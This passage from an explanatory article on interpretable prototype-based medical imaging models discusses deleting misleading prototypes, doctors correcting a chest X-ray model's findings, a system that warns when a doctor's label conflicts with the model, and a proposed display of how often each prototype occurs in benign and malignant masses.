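Removing a shared feature could upset the balance between class scores. Suppose a hip model adds 3 points to "fracture" for a worn joint, 2 points to "fracture" for a visible break, and 4 points to "no fracture" for a normal-looking bone shaft. A broken hip with all three patterns scores 5 to 4, and the model detects the fracture. If developers delete the worn-joint prototype because healthy hips match it too, the score becomes 2 to 4 and the model misses the fracture. The developers would have to refit the remaining weights, which Nauta and colleagues leave to future work.

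Huy and colleagues also asked doctors to look through the tuberculosis model's prototypes and discard any whose example images didn't show a meaningful sign. The model kept 1,386 of its 1,400 prototypes. Its macro-F1 fell from 94.4% to 94.0%, but the point of strongest response lay inside the marked tuberculosis lesion in 79.5% of cases, up from 60.9%.

Removing 1% of the prototypes had a surprisingly large effect. The deleted ones were probably among those the model relied on most, since the test used only the prototype that contributed most to the tuberculosis score. Huy and colleagues suspect that shortcuts explain the original model's slightly higher accuracy. The test measured location, not how specific the prototypes are to tuberculosis.

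**What deletion can lose.** The earlier example of an oval mass with a blurred margin shows why a shared sign may be worth keeping. Suppose half of all malignant masses and half of all benign ones are oval. The following invented numbers show how many of them have a blurred margin:

| | Malignant with a blurred margin | Benign with a blurred margin | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oval masses | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 8 |
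| Other masses | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1 |
| All masses | 65 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 2.2 |

The oval outline determines whether the blurred margin is evidence about cancer, although the outline alone is not. A model that ignores the outline would treat every blurred margin as moderate evidence, which is too weak for oval masses and too strong for the others.

ProtoPNet's simple sum can't combine separate prototypes for the outline and the margin in this way, but a more complex last layer could. *GRAPE* reports that, in one comparison on tuberculosis X-rays, replacing the sum with a small neural network raised macro-F1 from 80% to 87%. This suggests that the scores contained information that a sum misses, though not necessarily combinations of different findings. A more complex layer also makes the model harder to read, since a prototype no longer has one fixed weight.

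Before deleting a prototype, a team should refit the last layer without it and compare the two models on new images. If accuracy stays the same, the team has little reason to keep a prototype that misleads users. If accuracy falls, the team has to choose between a more accurate model and a clearer explanation, or keep the prototype and explain what it means.

### Correcting one image at a time

Doctors can also correct the model while they use it. In Huy and colleagues' system, a doctor who sees that the heart is normal can reject the finding "enlarged heart", which sets all of that finding's scores to zero for that image. She can also draw boxes around areas that the model should use or ignore. In a test with only one medical student and one dataset, rejecting findings in uncertain cases raised macro-F1 from 94.4% to 95.1%. These corrections don't change the prototypes, so they don't carry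 over to the next patient.

A doctor's correction can be wrong, so *GRAPE* checks it against the model. When a doctor draws a box and names a finding, the system averages the similarity of each finding's prototypes over the box. If another finding's average exceeds the named one's by more than 0.05, the system warns the doctor before applying the correction.

The researchers simulated errors by attaching the wrong finding to some of the boxes. They report several settings, with different balances between missed errors and false alarms. The last column below assumes that doctors name the wrong finding in 5% of boxes:

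| X-ray collection | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels flagged | Share of warnings that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 85.1% | 16.4% | 21% |
| Tuberculosis | 78.0% | 12.6% | 25% |
| Tuberculosis | 55.7% | 7.7% | 28% |
| Tuberculosis | 44.5% | 3.4% | 41% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 17.9% | 4.6% | 17% |

At the first setting, nearly four out of five warnings would be false, and doctors would probably start to ignore them. The researchers also chose this setting using the same images they tested it on, so it may do worse on new images. No clinicians took part in the study.

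The weaker result on ChestX-ray14, where the system flagged 73% of the correct boxes without the stricter threshold, may partly reflect shared features. The researchers suggest overlap among the dataset's 14 findings as one possible cause and imprecise boxes as another. If the network extracts similar features for two findings, the wrong one will often score higher even when the doctor is right, and the warning doesn't show whether the doctor or the model made the mistake.

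### Telling the user how specific a patch is

A hospital that can't retrain its model could still change what the screen shows. The following display is a proposal. Beside each match, it would show the best match from the other class and how often each prototype occurs in benign and malignant masses. For the mass with the round, bright outline, it might look like this, with invented rates:

| Prototype | Counts towards | Score in this image | Found in malignant masses | Found in benign masses |
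|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round mass, bright outline | Benign | 1.79 | 28% | 33% |
| Round mass, bright outline | Malignant | 1.61 | 30% | 25% |
| Spiculated margin | Malignant | Not found | 40% | 4% |

The radiologist would see that the outline is weak evidence either way and that the absence of a spiculated margin is more informative. That absence multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.60 / 0.96, or about 0.63, which would lower a 50% probability to 38%. The standard display lists only the strongest matches, so it leaves this out.

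The team can get these rates by counting the held-out images that score above the display cut-off, as described earlier. The display should also include the number of images used to calculate each rate.

Reporting how often a prototype matches masses in each class is safer than reporting what percentage of its matches were malignant. The malignant outline prototype matches 30% of malignant masses and 25% of benign ones, so in a test set with equal numbers of each, 55% of its matches would be malignant. At a clinic where only 1% of masses were malignant, that figure would fall to 1.2%. The 30% and 25% rates would stay the same, provided that the benign and malignant masses themselves were similar in both places.

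Disclosing the rates works best alongside named findings, because the rates don't show which property of the patch produced the match. The software could group prototypes that usually occur together and show one rate for the group, so that radiologists don't count the same outline several times.

The software could also show rates for combinations of features. In the example of oval masses, separate rates would make the outline look useless, but a joint rate would show that 40% of malignant and 5% of benign masses are both oval and blurred. The software would have to limit this to a few combinations chosen in advance, because even 20 prototypes form 190 pairs, many of which would occur in too few patients to give a reliable rate.
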